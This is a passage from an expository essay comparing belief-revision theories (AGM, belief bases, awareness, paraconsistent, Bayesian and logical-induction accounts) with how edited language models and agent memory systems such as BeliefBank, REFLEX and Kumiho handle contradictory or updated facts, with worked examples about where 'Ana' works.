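These premises cannot all be true, so we must reject at least one. The first two alone make her beliefs jointly inconsistent.

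Suppose she is 99% sure of each claim. Denying that she should believe each one is unattractive, because if 99% isn't enough for belief, people believe very little. A defender of belief sets could use "belief" only for what someone treats as certain, but then the theory would not apply to most of the answers that people want to edit.

If a writer is 99% sure of each of the 300 claims in her book, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She should therefore be about 95% sure that the book contains an error. The case for expecting errors is even stronger for language models, because benchmarks routinely count their mistakes.

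The principle about conjunctions is the easiest to give up, and Bayesian theories do without it. The author can accept each claim without accepting their conjunction, like the believer who accepts whatever is at least 90% likely. The remaining option is to accept the contradiction and use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, but she doesn't need one if she declines to believe the conjunction.

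Belief bases don't solve the paradox on their own, because Cn(A) still contains every conjunction of the base's members, but they show why consolidation would be a mistake here. If the claims are independent of one another, the only kernel of ⊥ contains all 300 claims and the preface. Full meet consolidation would therefore remove all 301 sentences. Removing any one of them would restore consistency, but the author has no reason to pick one claim over another, and withdrawing the preface would be dishonest.

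Full consistency is therefore too strict a requirement for a model whose output includes thousands of claims and a statement that some are wrong. But the paradox doesn't justify the contradictions about Ana. At least one sentence in any inconsistent set is false, so the members' probabilities of error must add up to at least 1, and average confidence across a set of k sentences can't reasonably exceed 1 − 1/k. This limit falls as the kernel shrinks, from 99.7% for the author's 301 sentences to 67% for the three in D and 50% for a direct pair p and ¬p.

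Small kernels also cause more trouble when someone acts on the answers. Suppose an assistant built on a language model arranges a visit to Ana's office. It queries the model about where she works and books a train to Turin, then rewords the question and books a hotel in Lyon. If she has only one workplace, the plan fails whichever city it is in. The author's belief that her book contains an error doesn't cause this kind of failure, because it doesn't require her to act against any particular claim. At most, it gives her a reason to check the most important claims.

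Checking also takes computation. Hase and colleagues list among their open problems how much computation a model should use to stay coherent rather than to pursue its goals. The assistant can reasonably ignore a conflict about Alice's mother while it is planning the trip, but it should settle where Ana works before it books anything. Until it does, the classical closure of D still contains every sentence in the language, including "Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", which no sensible assistant would conclude from conflicting beliefs about Ana's job.

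## Other theories that do without closure

Hansson's bases are not closed, but every operation on them uses Cn. When a believer contracts a base by p, the result must not imply p. They therefore have to find the subsets that imply p, however long the derivation, and only a perfect reasoner can be sure of having done this. If someone with base B, {l, l→f, ¬(l∧t), f}, deletes only f and overlooks that l and l→f also imply it, they may stop thinking that Ana lives in France, but by Hansson's definition they have not contracted by f.

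Revising a belief base can still take far too long even when the base is finite. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete, the same complexity class as recognizing tautologies. A theory for language models has to allow for unreliable reasoning as well as limited storage.

### Explicit and implicit belief

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished explicit beliefs, which someone actively holds to be true, from implicit beliefs, which follow from what they believe. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, defines both from a base. Each agent i has a base Bᵢ, and:

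- Agent i explicitly believes p if p ∈ Bᵢ.
- Agent i implicitly believes p if p is true in every state in the context that makes all the members of Bᵢ true.

The context contains the states compatible with the agents' common ground, which is what they all take for granted. Older logics of belief start from the worlds an agent considers possible and don't specify where those worlds come from, whereas Lorini derives them from the agent's belief base.

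Rules that people rarely state fit naturally in the common ground. Let l be "Ana works in Lyon", t "Ana works in Turin" and f "Ana lives in France". Suppose the common ground contains l→f and the one-workplace rule ¬(l∧t), and the believer's base contains only l. They explicitly believe l and implicitly believe f and ¬t. The definitions describe beliefs at a single moment, but we can add revision by letting an operation such as Hansson's act on the base. To accept t, the believer has to drop l, because an operation on the base can't remove the rules in the common ground. The new base is {t}, which leaves them with no view on f.

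Success here means that t is in the base. If the believer added t without dropping l, there would be no state in the context where both t and l are true, so the believer would implicitly believe every sentence. Lorini's consistency condition rules this out by requiring at least one state to remain.

For a language model, B_0(M) could serve as the explicit beliefs. But implicit belief is still closed under Cn, so a consequence one step away has the same status as one that takes a thousand steps. In 2004 Yongmei Liu, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Levesque proposed an infinite series of levels of belief to distinguish such cases. A sentence belongs to a level if the agent can conclude it within a given amount of effort. These levels are close to B_n(M), except that a model's reasoning can also overturn a correct answer it gave immediately.

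Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1988, starts from a closed set of sentences and filters it. In Halpern and Pucella's definition, an agent knows p if p is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible and the agent is also aware of p. Lorini's logic works in the opposite direction, generating a closed set from the explicit beliefs. The two are closely related, since Lorini can translate his logic into awareness logic.

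New information can change either part of an awareness model. Learning t changes which worlds the agent considers possible, and the agent comes to believe t only if they are also aware of it. A question can also change awareness, so someone who has never thought about where Ana lives may become aware of f when asked, and then believe it at once. This describes a language model that knows an answer but needs the right prompt, but not one that fails to combine two facts even when the question mentions everything it needs.

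Halpern and Pucella explain that awareness logic can represent any finite set of sentences as an agent's knowledge, provided that the agent may consider no world possible at all. It can therefore represent any finite B_n(M), but then no principle about what agents know remains valid, and the theory can't predict a model's answers because it fits every possible pattern of them. If the agent has to consider at least one world possible, everything it knows must be true together in that world, so awareness logic can no longer describe a model that contradicts itself.

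### Limits on memory and attention

Wassermann (1998), in *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, points out that the AGM believer is a perfect reasoner with infinite memory. Her own framework distinguishes beliefs by whether they are explicitly represented, whether they are active, and whether the agent accepts them fully or only provisionally. A set of basic operations changes these statuses. In the article version, *Resource bounded belief revision*, the active propositions are those within the agent's current field of attention, and Harman's advice about clutter guides the construction.

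Suppose the believer keeps base A, {l, l→f, ¬(l∧t)}, in memory and hears that Ana works in Turin (t). They hold t provisionally while they consider it. To notice a conflict, they have to bring to mind both l and the one-workplace rule, ¬(l∧t). If they think only of l, they see no conflict, since Ana could have two jobs, and they accept t fully. This revision makes only their active beliefs consistent. The base in memory is now inconsistent and stays that way until something makes them think of l, t and the rule together.

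Language models behave somewhat like Wassermann's agent if we treat the prompt as the active part. They combine facts in a prompt much better than facts they learned separately, and a model edited to give a new answer can return to the old one when the text mentions it. The analogy is weaker for memory, because the agent moves sentences in and out of attention, but nobody can list the sentences in a model's weights.

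Wassermann and Hansson (1999), in *Local Change*, restrict the consequence operator. Since an agent uses only a small part of its beliefs at a time, a change should affect only the relevant part of the base. In outline, if A_p is the part of base A that is relevant to p, then p is a local consequence of A when p ∈ Cn(A_p). They use an operator of this kind to define local versions of contraction and revision.

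Local consequence limits the damage from a contradiction. D = {l, t, ¬(l∧t)} is inconsistent, but nothing in it is relevant to who wrote *Hamlet*, so "Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" is not a local consequence of D. Locality can also greatly reduce computation. If 300 atomic sentences fall into 30 unrelated groups of ten, checking each group separately takes 30 truth tables of 1,024 rows, or 30,720 rows in all, while a single table for all 300 would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

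Relevance is hard to define. One criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Nuel Belnap, counts two sentences as relevant to each other if we need some of the same atomic sentences to express both. In 1999 Rohit Parikh used this idea to divide a belief set into parts that share no atomic sentences, and required that a revision leave unchanged any part unrelated to the new information. The belief set stays deductively closed, and a believer who learns where Ana works doesn't forget that water boils at 100 °C.

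Ana's case shows why it matters whether we divide a base or a closed set. Base A connects l and t through the one-workplace rule, but this connection disappears when we divide its closure K, because K is also the closure of {l, ¬t, f}, in which no two sentences share an atomic sentence. Parikh's condition therefore treats Ana's job in Lyon as irrelevant to whether she works in Turin. A believer who learns t must keep l and give up the rule, even if they were most confident in the rule.

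Relevance in either sense poorly predicts where an edit to a language model will have side effects, because these effects depend more on how similar the model's internal states are.

Natasha Alechina, Mark Jago and Brian Logan weakened inference in another way. Their agents reason by applying if–then rules, and their beliefs are closed only under the weak logic this produces. Contraction then takes time proportional to the size of the problem and satisfies the basic AGM postulates except Recovery.

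Revision is less straightforward, because the Levi identity works badly with a weak logic. Suppose the agent believes l and has the rule t→¬l, which it can apply only forwards. It never derives ¬t, so contracting by ¬t removes nothing. When it then adds t, it derives ¬l, which contradicts l. Alechina, Jago and Logan therefore defined revision differently, in a way that satisfies all but one of the six basic postulates. An agent that can use a rule in only one direction matches the reversal curse better than a perfect reasoner does. But it still applies every rule whose conditions it believes, which language models often fail to do.

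Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini treat each inference as an event. In their logic, explicit beliefs form through perception or inference, so an agent believes a conclusion only once it has drawn it. A language model's written reasoning works similarly, except that its steps can be wrong and its conclusions usually disappear when the conversation ends.

### Equivalent sentences with different topics

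Someone can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without believing Fermat's last theorem, although both are true in every possible world. Hyperintensional theories distinguish such sentences. In 2019 Francesco Berto proposed one that uses topics, and Özgün and Berto, in *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, extended it to changes of belief. An agent believes p if and only if:

1. p is true in all the worlds the agent considers most plausible, and
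2. τ(p) ⊑ b, where τ(p) is the topic of p and b is everything whose subject matter the agent has grasped.

Logical connectives add nothing to a sentence's topic. "Ana works in Lyon" and "Ana does not work in Lyon" have the same topic, and the topic of both p∧q and p∨q is the combined topic of p and q.

Let c be "Ana's employer hedges its currency risk". The sentence l is logically equivalent to l∧(c∨¬c), but someone who has no idea what hedging is can believe l without believing l∧(c∨¬c). The theory therefore gives up closure for consequences that introduce a new topic, including some tautologies and logical equivalents. Revision changes which worlds are most plausible and can also extend the agent's grasp of topics. Revising by l∧(c∨¬c) may lead the agent to grasp what c is about, which revising by l would not do. Logically equivalent inputs can thus have different effects, which violates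 Extensionality.

Success now requires the agent to understand what the new sentence is about as well as be persuaded of it. Consistency still holds, since the agent never believes both p and ¬p. An inconsistent message doesn't make the agent believe everything.

Within the topics an agent has grasped, though, belief is still fully closed. Özgün and Berto acknowledge that their agents have unlimited computing power and work out every relevant consequence. An agent who believes that Ana works in Turin and that Turin is in Italy, and who knows what working in Italy means, must also believe that Ana works in Italy. Language models fail at this kind of inference. The theory also fails to explain the reversal curse, because a fact and its reverse have the same topic and are true in the same worlds.

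It is a more useful comparison for the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, after which models answered "Syria" even when the prompt contained "not". A sentence and its negation share a topic but have opposite truth conditions, so the edit seems to have changed what the model associates with the topic without settling what the model treats as true about it.

*A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision* is closer to Hansson's theory. It adopts the idea behind base-generated revision, that change should happen on something much smaller than a belief set. In its semantics, beliefs arise from collections of information and change because those collections change. The logic is also paraconsistent, so conflicting information does not lead an agent to believe everything.

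### Reasoning with a contradiction

Graham Priest's logic of paradox, a standard example of a paraconsistent logic, allows a sentence to be true, false or both. A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is at least true (true or both) whenever all the premises are. Suppose l is both true and false, and q is only false. Then l∨q and ¬l are at least true, but q is not, so q does not follow from them. This blocks the step that classical logic uses to derive every sentence from a contradiction.

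A believer who uses such a logic can revise by adding the new sentence and removing nothing. This guarantees success, and consistency requires only that the believer not believe everything. D meets this requirement, because all three of its members are at least true if t is true and l is both true and false.

The logic loses some good inferences as well. In base A, l→f amounts to ¬l∨f, which is at least true whenever l is both true and false, even if f is only false. So f no longer follows from l and l→f, although base A is consistent. Priest later proposed considering only the cases with as few contradictions as possible. Base A can be true without any, so f follows again. If we add l→f to D, either l or t has to be both true and false. In the case where only t is, f has to be true, but in the case where l is, f can be false, so f doesn't follow. The believer therefore withholds judgement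 on whether Ana lives in France, which is reasonable when the report about Lyon is in doubt.

Paraconsistent revision fits a model that gives contradictory answers about Ana's job but still answers sensibly about *Hamlet*. However, it doesn't determine where to book a hotel, so an assistant that has to act still needs consolidation. In Priest's logic, anyone who believes l and ¬l also believes l∧¬l. A model that answers l to one prompt and ¬l to another would probably answer "no" if a single prompt asked whether both are true. Local change describes that pattern better if the two answers come from separate parts of the base.

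### Why a Bayesian agent is logically omniscient

Bayesian theories replace belief with credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Like the 90% threshold for belief, this gives up closure under conjunction but still constrains credence in whatever follows from a single sentence. If q follows from p, then Pr(p) ≤ Pr(q). Logically equivalent sentences therefore have the same probability, and every tautology has probability 1.

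Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as any mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't can arrange such bets, so only a logically omniscient agent can avoid them.

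For Ana, the laws of probability require

Pr(f) ≥ Pr(l) + Pr(l→f) − 1.

If the believer is 95% sure of each of the two premises, they must be at least 90% sure that Ana lives in France. A theory of full belief can't represent how small doubts add up over long arguments.

Bayesians revise by conditioning. An agent who learns t changes its credence in f to Pr(f | t) = Pr(f∧t)/Pr(t). Success then means having credence 1 in t, and consistency means obeying the laws of probability. Conditioning requires Pr(t) > 0, so the standard rule does not cover news to which the agent previously gave credence 0.

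Conditional probabilities can also distinguish people who agree now but would respond differently to new information, as bases can. Suppose two people are each 90% sure that Ana lives in France and 5% sure that she works in Turin. Given that she works in Turin, one puts the chance that she lives in France at 20% and the other at 80%. If they learn that she does work in Turin, they will disagree about whether she lives in France, like the believers with bases A and B. But the laws of probability don't determine these conditional credences, and a complete set of credences over ten atomic sentences requires 1,023 independent numbers, compared with a handful of sentences in a base.

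### An edited model and exact Bayesian answers

Hase and colleagues tested whether an edited model changes its probabilities as a Bayesian would. The right response to new evidence depends on the model's background beliefs, which nobody knows in full for an ordinary model, so they used an artificial corpus in which some properties, such as occupation, depended on others, such as place of education. The corpus had 204 million tokens and described 100,000 true facts, using ten relations in five dependent pairs. They trained an 83-million-weight model on it, which memorized more than 90% of the facts.

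The Bayesian model worked from counts. It began with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and added the number of times each answer appeared in the corpus. For someone's occupation, it averaged over the places where they might have studied:

Pr(occupation) = Σ Pr(occupation | school) × Pr(school)

An edit counted as new evidence, either 1,000 observations of the new answer or just enough to make it 95% probable. Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases and edited the language model with LoRA. They then compared its answers with the Bayesian model's:

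| Measure | Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all edits | The edited fact | 96% | 100% |
| Agreement, all edits | Another fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% |
| Agreement, edits that should change a dependent fact | The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement, edits that should change a dependent fact | The dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in probability, edits that should change a dependent fact | The dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

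In one case, an edit changed where a language model said a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but in the edited model it did not.

The 1% is roughly what a model would score if it left its answers unchanged, because in these cases the old answer had become wrong. Agreement on facts about other subjects moved by no more than one percentage point.

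The test also measured whether probabilities obeyed simple logical laws, such as Pr(¬p) = 1 − Pr(p). The average violation for negation was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. The violations for "and" and "or" stayed at 0.34 and 0.21. The model seems never to have learned what these words mean, so the test can't show how editing would affect a model that had. Hase and colleagues expect a larger model might do better. They also gave their Bayesian model an advantage by specifying which relations depended on which.

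Under Hansson's theory, the unchanged occupation would not be an error. Studying at a particular school makes some occupations more likely but does not imply any of them, so the occupation isn't a derived belief, and changing the school in the base doesn't remove any support for it. Many consequences people expect from an edit are of this kind. A base can represent them only by including a rule such as "Graduates of this school are architects", which has exceptions.

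Applying the Bayesian standard to ordinary models requires choosing which credence to measure. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by writing that it is 80% sure. An edit might change the probability without changing the written confidence.

### Credences that become coherent over time

Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction for reasoners who have not yet worked out the consequences of their premises. Logical induction treats credences as prices in a market. On day n, Pₙ(p) is the price of a share that pays $1 if p is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process, such as a theorem prover, produces a growing set of proven sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ….

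A trader is a method of buying and selling shares in response to the prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, a computable logical inductor exists.

The logical induction criterion does not require any kind of closure on any particular day, but the market corrects mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the theorem prover starts with two premises for each of an endless series of people: that they work in a certain city, and that anyone who works there lives in a certain country. Suppose it takes a long time to derive where each person lives. If the market keeps pricing these conclusions at 60 cents, a trader can keep buying them and collect $1 each time the prover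 derives one. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such conclusions close to $1 before the prover derives them. It can still be wrong about any one person, because a single mistake costs only a limited amount.

The price of each sentence also has to converge. If it kept rising and falling substantially forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so the reasoner becomes consistent in the limit. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

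Logical induction, like B_n(M), allows a model to hold premises for some time before it accepts their consequences. But its guarantees concern the limit, so they don't bound how long any particular conclusion will take. A logical inductor also builds on its earlier prices, whereas a language model with fixed weights starts over in each conversation.

Logical induction is not a theory of revision either. The deductive process never withdraws a sentence, so once it has accepted l and the one-workplace rule, it can't accept t without becoming inconsistent. Success is close to automatic for proven sentences, whose prices approach $1, but the theory has no step for deciding which premise was wrong.

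### Two failures of an edited model

The theories differ in which failures they can describe. The table compares two models. The first affirms that Ana works in Turin and that Turin is in Italy, but does not affirm that she works in Italy. The second affirms all three members of D. In the Bayesian row, "affirms" means "has a high credence in".

| Theory | What it drops from closure | Missing the conclusion about Italy | Affirming all of D |
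|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit and implicit belief | Consequences that are not in the base, for explicit belief only | Possible, but the conclusion is an implicit belief | Ruled out by the consistency condition |
| Awareness logic | Consequences the agent is not aware of | Possible until the agent becomes aware of the conclusion | Possible only if the agent may consider no world possible |
| Resource-bounded change | Consequences the agent has not worked out | Possible | Possible until all three sentences are active together |
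| Local change | Consequences that depend on irrelevant beliefs | Impossible if both premises count as relevant | Possible, with the damage confined to one part of the base |
| Topic-sensitive belief | Consequences on topics the agent has not grasped | Impossible once the agent grasps the topics | Impossible |
| Paraconsistent revision | The step from a contradiction to every sentence | Depends on the logic | Possible |
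| Bayesian credence | Conjunctions of likely sentences | Impossible if the credences in both premises are high enough | Impossible if each credence is above two-thirds |
| Logical induction | Any consequence, for a limited time | Possible for a time | Possible for a time |

Resource-bounded change describes both failures most naturally because it represents what the agent has stored separately from what it is currently thinking about. But to predict when a particular model will fail, we would need to know which sentences it has stored and which of them a prompt makes active. A designer can know both by keeping the sentences outside the model.

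## Systems that keep an explicit belief base beside the model

If a system stores what it treats as true as sentences outside the model, those sentences are literally a belief base. Someone can list them and delete one without changing the others, whereas nobody can list the facts in a model's weights. SERAC, the editor that keeps its edits as text, is a simple example. But its base contains only edits, and it uses at most one of them per question, so it can't combine two edits or detect that they conflict.

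### Choosing truth values at the lowest cost

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built a store that checks its beliefs against one another. They asked a question-answering model called Macaw whether simple statements about animals and plants were true. They stored each answer as a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence, as in ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The label "false" means the system believes the sentence's negation.

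The rules that connect these sentences came from outside the model. The researchers drew 2,612 of them from public databases, such as "If X is a dog, X has a tail" and "If X is a bird, X is not a fish", and gave them weights too. A solver then looks for the labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = λ × (weights of the answers it changes) + (weights of the rules it violates)

The number λ sets how much the model's confidence counts relative to the rules. Computer scientists call this a weighted MaxSAT problem.

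Suppose a model affirms that Ana works in Lyon (l) with weight 0.6 and that she works in Turin (t) with weight 0.9. The rule that she works in only one city, ¬(l∧t), has weight 1, and λ is 1. Changing the answer about Lyon adds a penalty of 0.6, which is less than the penalty for changing the answer about Turin or violating the rule, so the solver labels l false.

BeliefBank can also remind the model of up to three stored beliefs when it asks a new question. Macaw said that swallows have gills, but changed its answer when the prompt included its earlier statement that a swallow is not a fish. Kassner and colleagues tested both mechanisms on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants:

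| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With reminders | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |

Consistency here is the share of applicable rules that the labels satisfy. Using the solver and reminders together raised accuracy slightly further, to 86.6.

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the rules. People labelled only some of the statements, and the researchers derived the other labels from the same rules the solver enforces, so obeying the rules brings a system's answers closer to the labels. Macaw also answered yes far too often, even to "A poodle is a bathroom", and rules that make categories mutually exclusive are good at catching such errors.

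### Changing a belief instead of deleting it

Consolidation, which restores consistency by removing members of the base, could turn the three sentences about Ana into {t, ¬(l∧t)}. BeliefBank's solver instead produces {¬l, t, ¬(l∧t)}, which violates Inclusion because ¬l was not in the original base.

Both results have the same closure, because t and the rule already imply ¬l. More generally, if all the weights are positive, the answers and rules the solver keeps imply the negation of every answer it changes. Suppose the solver changed s to ¬s, but what it kept did not imply ¬s. Then some other set of labels would satisfy s as well as everything the solver kept. The total weight of the answers and rules those labels violated would be lower, so the solver would have selected them instead. In Hansson's terms, the solver selects the remainder with the greatest total weight and then adds the negation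 of each answer it dropped.

The difference matters if the beliefs change again. If the report about Turin turns out to be wrong and the system withdraws t, the consolidated base no longer implies anything about whether Ana works in Lyon. The other base still implies that she doesn't, because it contains ¬l as a separate belief. BeliefBank largely avoids this problem by running the solver on the model's original answers each time, so those answers and the rules are the actual base, and the labels are derived from them.

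The solver also has to label every sentence true or false, so it must choose between Lyon and Turin even if their weights are equal, whereas full meet consolidation can drop both.

Kassner and colleagues describe a case in which the solver replaced a correct answer with a false one. Macaw answered that a rat is not a cat, but several weak rules supported the opposite answer because rats have tails and catch mice. Together these rules outweighed Macaw's answer and a strong rule supporting it, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Deleting Macaw's answer instead wouldn't have helped, because the beliefs and rules that the solver kept still imply that a rat is a cat.

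### Rules from the model itself

Two years later, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which uses no hand-written rules. REFLEX turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and prompts the model for other statements that would together entail it. It then checks whether the model accepts each of those statements and the inference from them. It repeats this for the supporting statements down to a fixed depth and adds the negation of every statement. The resulting graph has over 350 nodes on average. As in BeliefBank, a solver labels each statement true or false, and REFLEX discards any rule that the final labels violate.

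In one example, a model with 11 billion weights said that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do too, and it was more confident about spiders. REFLEX found the conflicts in the graph and changed the answer about spiders to false. These are the results on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
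| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy hardly changed. BeliefBank's rules added information that its model lacked or didn't use, whereas REFLEX can only make a model's own beliefs consistent. If the model is confident in a false belief, the solver may change a true one to fit it. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and about 30% involved a missing rule, such as the rule that a person with two lungs can survive losing one.

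REFLEX builds a new graph for each question, so its answers to two questions can still conflict. It also leaves the model unchanged, so someone who asks the model directly will still be told that spiders give live birth. Kassner and colleagues leave passing corrections back to the model for future work. But a user of REFLEX sees the answer the solver derives from the graph instead of the model's own answer.

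### How Kumiho stores a change

An agent is a language model that carries out long tasks using other software, and a solver can't supply every sentence for it. Agents usually have a memory of stored text, and a search adds relevant passages from it to the prompt. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) presents Kumiho, a memory of this kind based on Hansson's theory. Park's company, Kumiho Inc., sells the system as a cloud service.

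Kumiho organizes its contents into items, such as "ana-workplace". Each item has a series of snapshots, which Park calls revisions and which nobody can alter once they exist. Tags such as "current" point to particular snapshots, and the belief base is the content of all the tagged snapshots. The operations work as follows:

| Operation | What Kumiho does |
|---|---|
| Expansion | Creates a snapshot with the old content plus the new sentence, and tags it. |
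| Revision | Creates a snapshot with the new sentence, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the tag. |
| Contraction | Removes the tags from every snapshot that contains the sentence, or marks the item as deprecated so that searches skip it. |

If Ana moves to Turin, the tag moves from the "Lyon" snapshot to a new "Turin" one. The old snapshot stays in the graph, so someone can check what the belief base contained last month or restore that snapshot by moving the tag back.

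Snapshots can also have dependency links. If "Ana lives in France" is linked to the snapshot about her job, Kumiho can list it for review when the job changes, and the agent then decides whether to revise the belief. The agent gets no warning if no one created that link.

Park claims that Kumiho satisfies all the basic AGM postulates for revision except Closure, and that it also satisfies Relevance and Core-retainment for contraction. It violates Recovery by design.

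### What the proofs establish

The proofs use a very simple logic whose atomic sentences are ground triples of an item, a property and a value, such as ⟨ana-workplace, summary, "Lyon"⟩. The language also has the usual connectives, but the base contains only triples, and Kumiho never tests what the triples imply. No triple implies or contradicts another. An agent can store the text "Anyone who works in Lyon works in France", but in the logic this text is a value with no internal structure.

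Park defends this as a deliberate trade-off. Giorgos Flouris and others proved in 2005 that description logics, which many knowledge bases use to define categories, can't satisfy the AGM postulates for revision. A weaker logic avoids that result, and storing separate facts may not require a stronger one.

However, a logic this weak makes some postulates trivial. Every set of triples is consistent, including one that places Ana's only job in both Lyon and Turin, so Consistency holds whatever Kumiho removes. Extensionality requires equivalent sentences to have the same effect, but two triples are equivalent only if they are identical. If an agent records Ana's job under "ana-workplace" one day and "ana-employer" the next, the postulate doesn't require Kumiho to treat the two entries alike. Park acknowledges this limitation.

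Vacuity is a more serious problem. It requires a believer to keep every existing belief if the new sentence contradicts none of them, and no triple contradicts another. When Kumiho receives "Turin", it should keep "Lyon", but it moves the tag and drops "Lyon". In an example where a user's favourite colour changes from blue to black, Park says that Vacuity doesn't apply because the two beliefs contradict each other. They do in ordinary English, but if the triples contradict each other, they aren't independent, and the proofs of Consistency and Extensionality rely on their independence. A rule like ¬(l∧t) would express the conflict, but Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things the logic can't express.

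The proofs about contraction have a similar gap. The postulates Relevance and Core-retainment allow contraction to remove a sentence only if it could help to imply the one being given up. Since no triple helps to imply another, contracting by one triple may remove only that triple. But Kumiho removes the whole snapshot. If one snapshot records both Ana's workplace and her profession, giving up the workplace also removes the profession. Park concedes that putting the extra triple back would not restore the contracted one, but argues that storing them together connects them enough. The postulates require implication, so the proofs fail in this case. The proofs do work if every snapshot contains a single triple, which Kumiho also allows.

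With one triple per snapshot, though, Recovery holds too, since removing a triple and adding it again restores the original base. Recovery fails only when contraction also removes other triples that don't return when the contracted one is added back. Relevance forbids those losses, so Kumiho can't both satisfy Relevance and violate Recovery when it contracts by a single triple.

Hansson's bases handle cases like Cleopatra's, where the believer gives up a disjunction that two beliefs each imply. Kumiho looks only for snapshots that explicitly contain the sentence to be given up. If asked to give up "Cleopatra had a son or a daughter", it would find no such snapshot and remove nothing, although the triples about her son and her daughter each imply the sentence. Success for contraction is one of Hansson's postulates, but Park doesn't claim that Kumiho satisfies it.

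Park also tested Kumiho on 49 automated scenarios covering the seven claimed postulates, and it passed them all. Each scenario created beliefs, changed them and checked the graph. Some changed the same item ten times in quick succession, and others used items with similar names, such as "color" and "colour". Such tests can catch programming errors, but they can't repair a gap in a proof, and none of them checks a model's answers.

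Kumiho shows that a memory can replace a belief, keep the old one for inspection and list the beliefs that may need to change as a result. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) cites it as showing that AGM's guarantees are feasible for agent memory, but these useful version-control features don't depend on the AGM postulates.

### From the store to the answer

A revised store affects a model only through the text that reaches its prompt. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for this, which in simplified form is:

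y ∼ f_θ(x ⊕ ψ(S; q))

Here ψ searches the store S for entries relevant to a query q, and ⊕ combines them with the rest of the prompt, x. A model with weights θ then produces the answer y. Revising S leaves θ unchanged, so the revision affects the answer only if the search finds the new entry and the model uses it.

The search can fail even when the store is correct. After the favourite colour changed from blue to black in Kumiho, a search returned both colours and ranked blue higher, with a score of 4.70 to 3.27. The search should have excluded blue by Park's definition, because the tag had moved from blue to black. Kumiho leaves such conflicts to the agent, which is instructed to prefer the newer memory. In tests of *SAGE* (2026), another graph-based memory, 36 of 39 errors on questions about updated facts occurred because the relevant entries, though in the store, were not among the ten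 that reached the model.

A model can also fail to use the right entry when it is in the prompt. Park tested Kumiho on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark that checks whether an agent applies information from an old conversation to a new one with little obvious connection to it. Kumiho retrieved a relevant memory for 395 of the 401 questions, and GPT-4o answered 374 correctly. In 21 of the 27 failures, the right memory was in the prompt. In one, the memory stated that a woman named Joanna had given up sugar, but the model matched the cheerful tone of a remark about desserts and made up a detail about ice cream. The benchmark's creators repeated the test and got a score in the mid-80s instead of 93%.

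*Operative Contexts* distinguishes what an agent has stored from its operative context, the information that guides its behaviour. An outdated memory can be part of that context without the user noticing. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asks for resources on Indian classical music. The agent finds suitable ones but still connects them to the user's old interest in the Pacific Islands. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) studies agents that act on an outdated memory even when the current context contains the right answer. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that agents violate a user's correction most of the time even when they have recalled it.

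### Beyond single records

One response is to design the memory so that a change affects more than one entry. Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argue that creating, reading, updating and deleting records is not enough. In their example, a project's deadline moves from March 15 to April 20. A memory that only adds records keeps both dates, and one that replaces the date may still leave the project's milestones unchanged.

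One proposal lists six conditions for a correct memory. For instance, queries must return the latest value as current, and a change to one entry must trigger a check of the entries that depend on it. Each retrieval must also make an entry less likely to fade from memory. This helps keep useful facts, but it also protects false beliefs that people often ask about.

Orogat and Mansour say that no system built on record-level operations can meet all six conditions, but they call their arguments "structural claims, not theorems". Their argument is about which operations a memory should offer, since their own prototype stores its data in an ordinary graph database and builds the extra operations on top. They report no benchmark results for the prototype.

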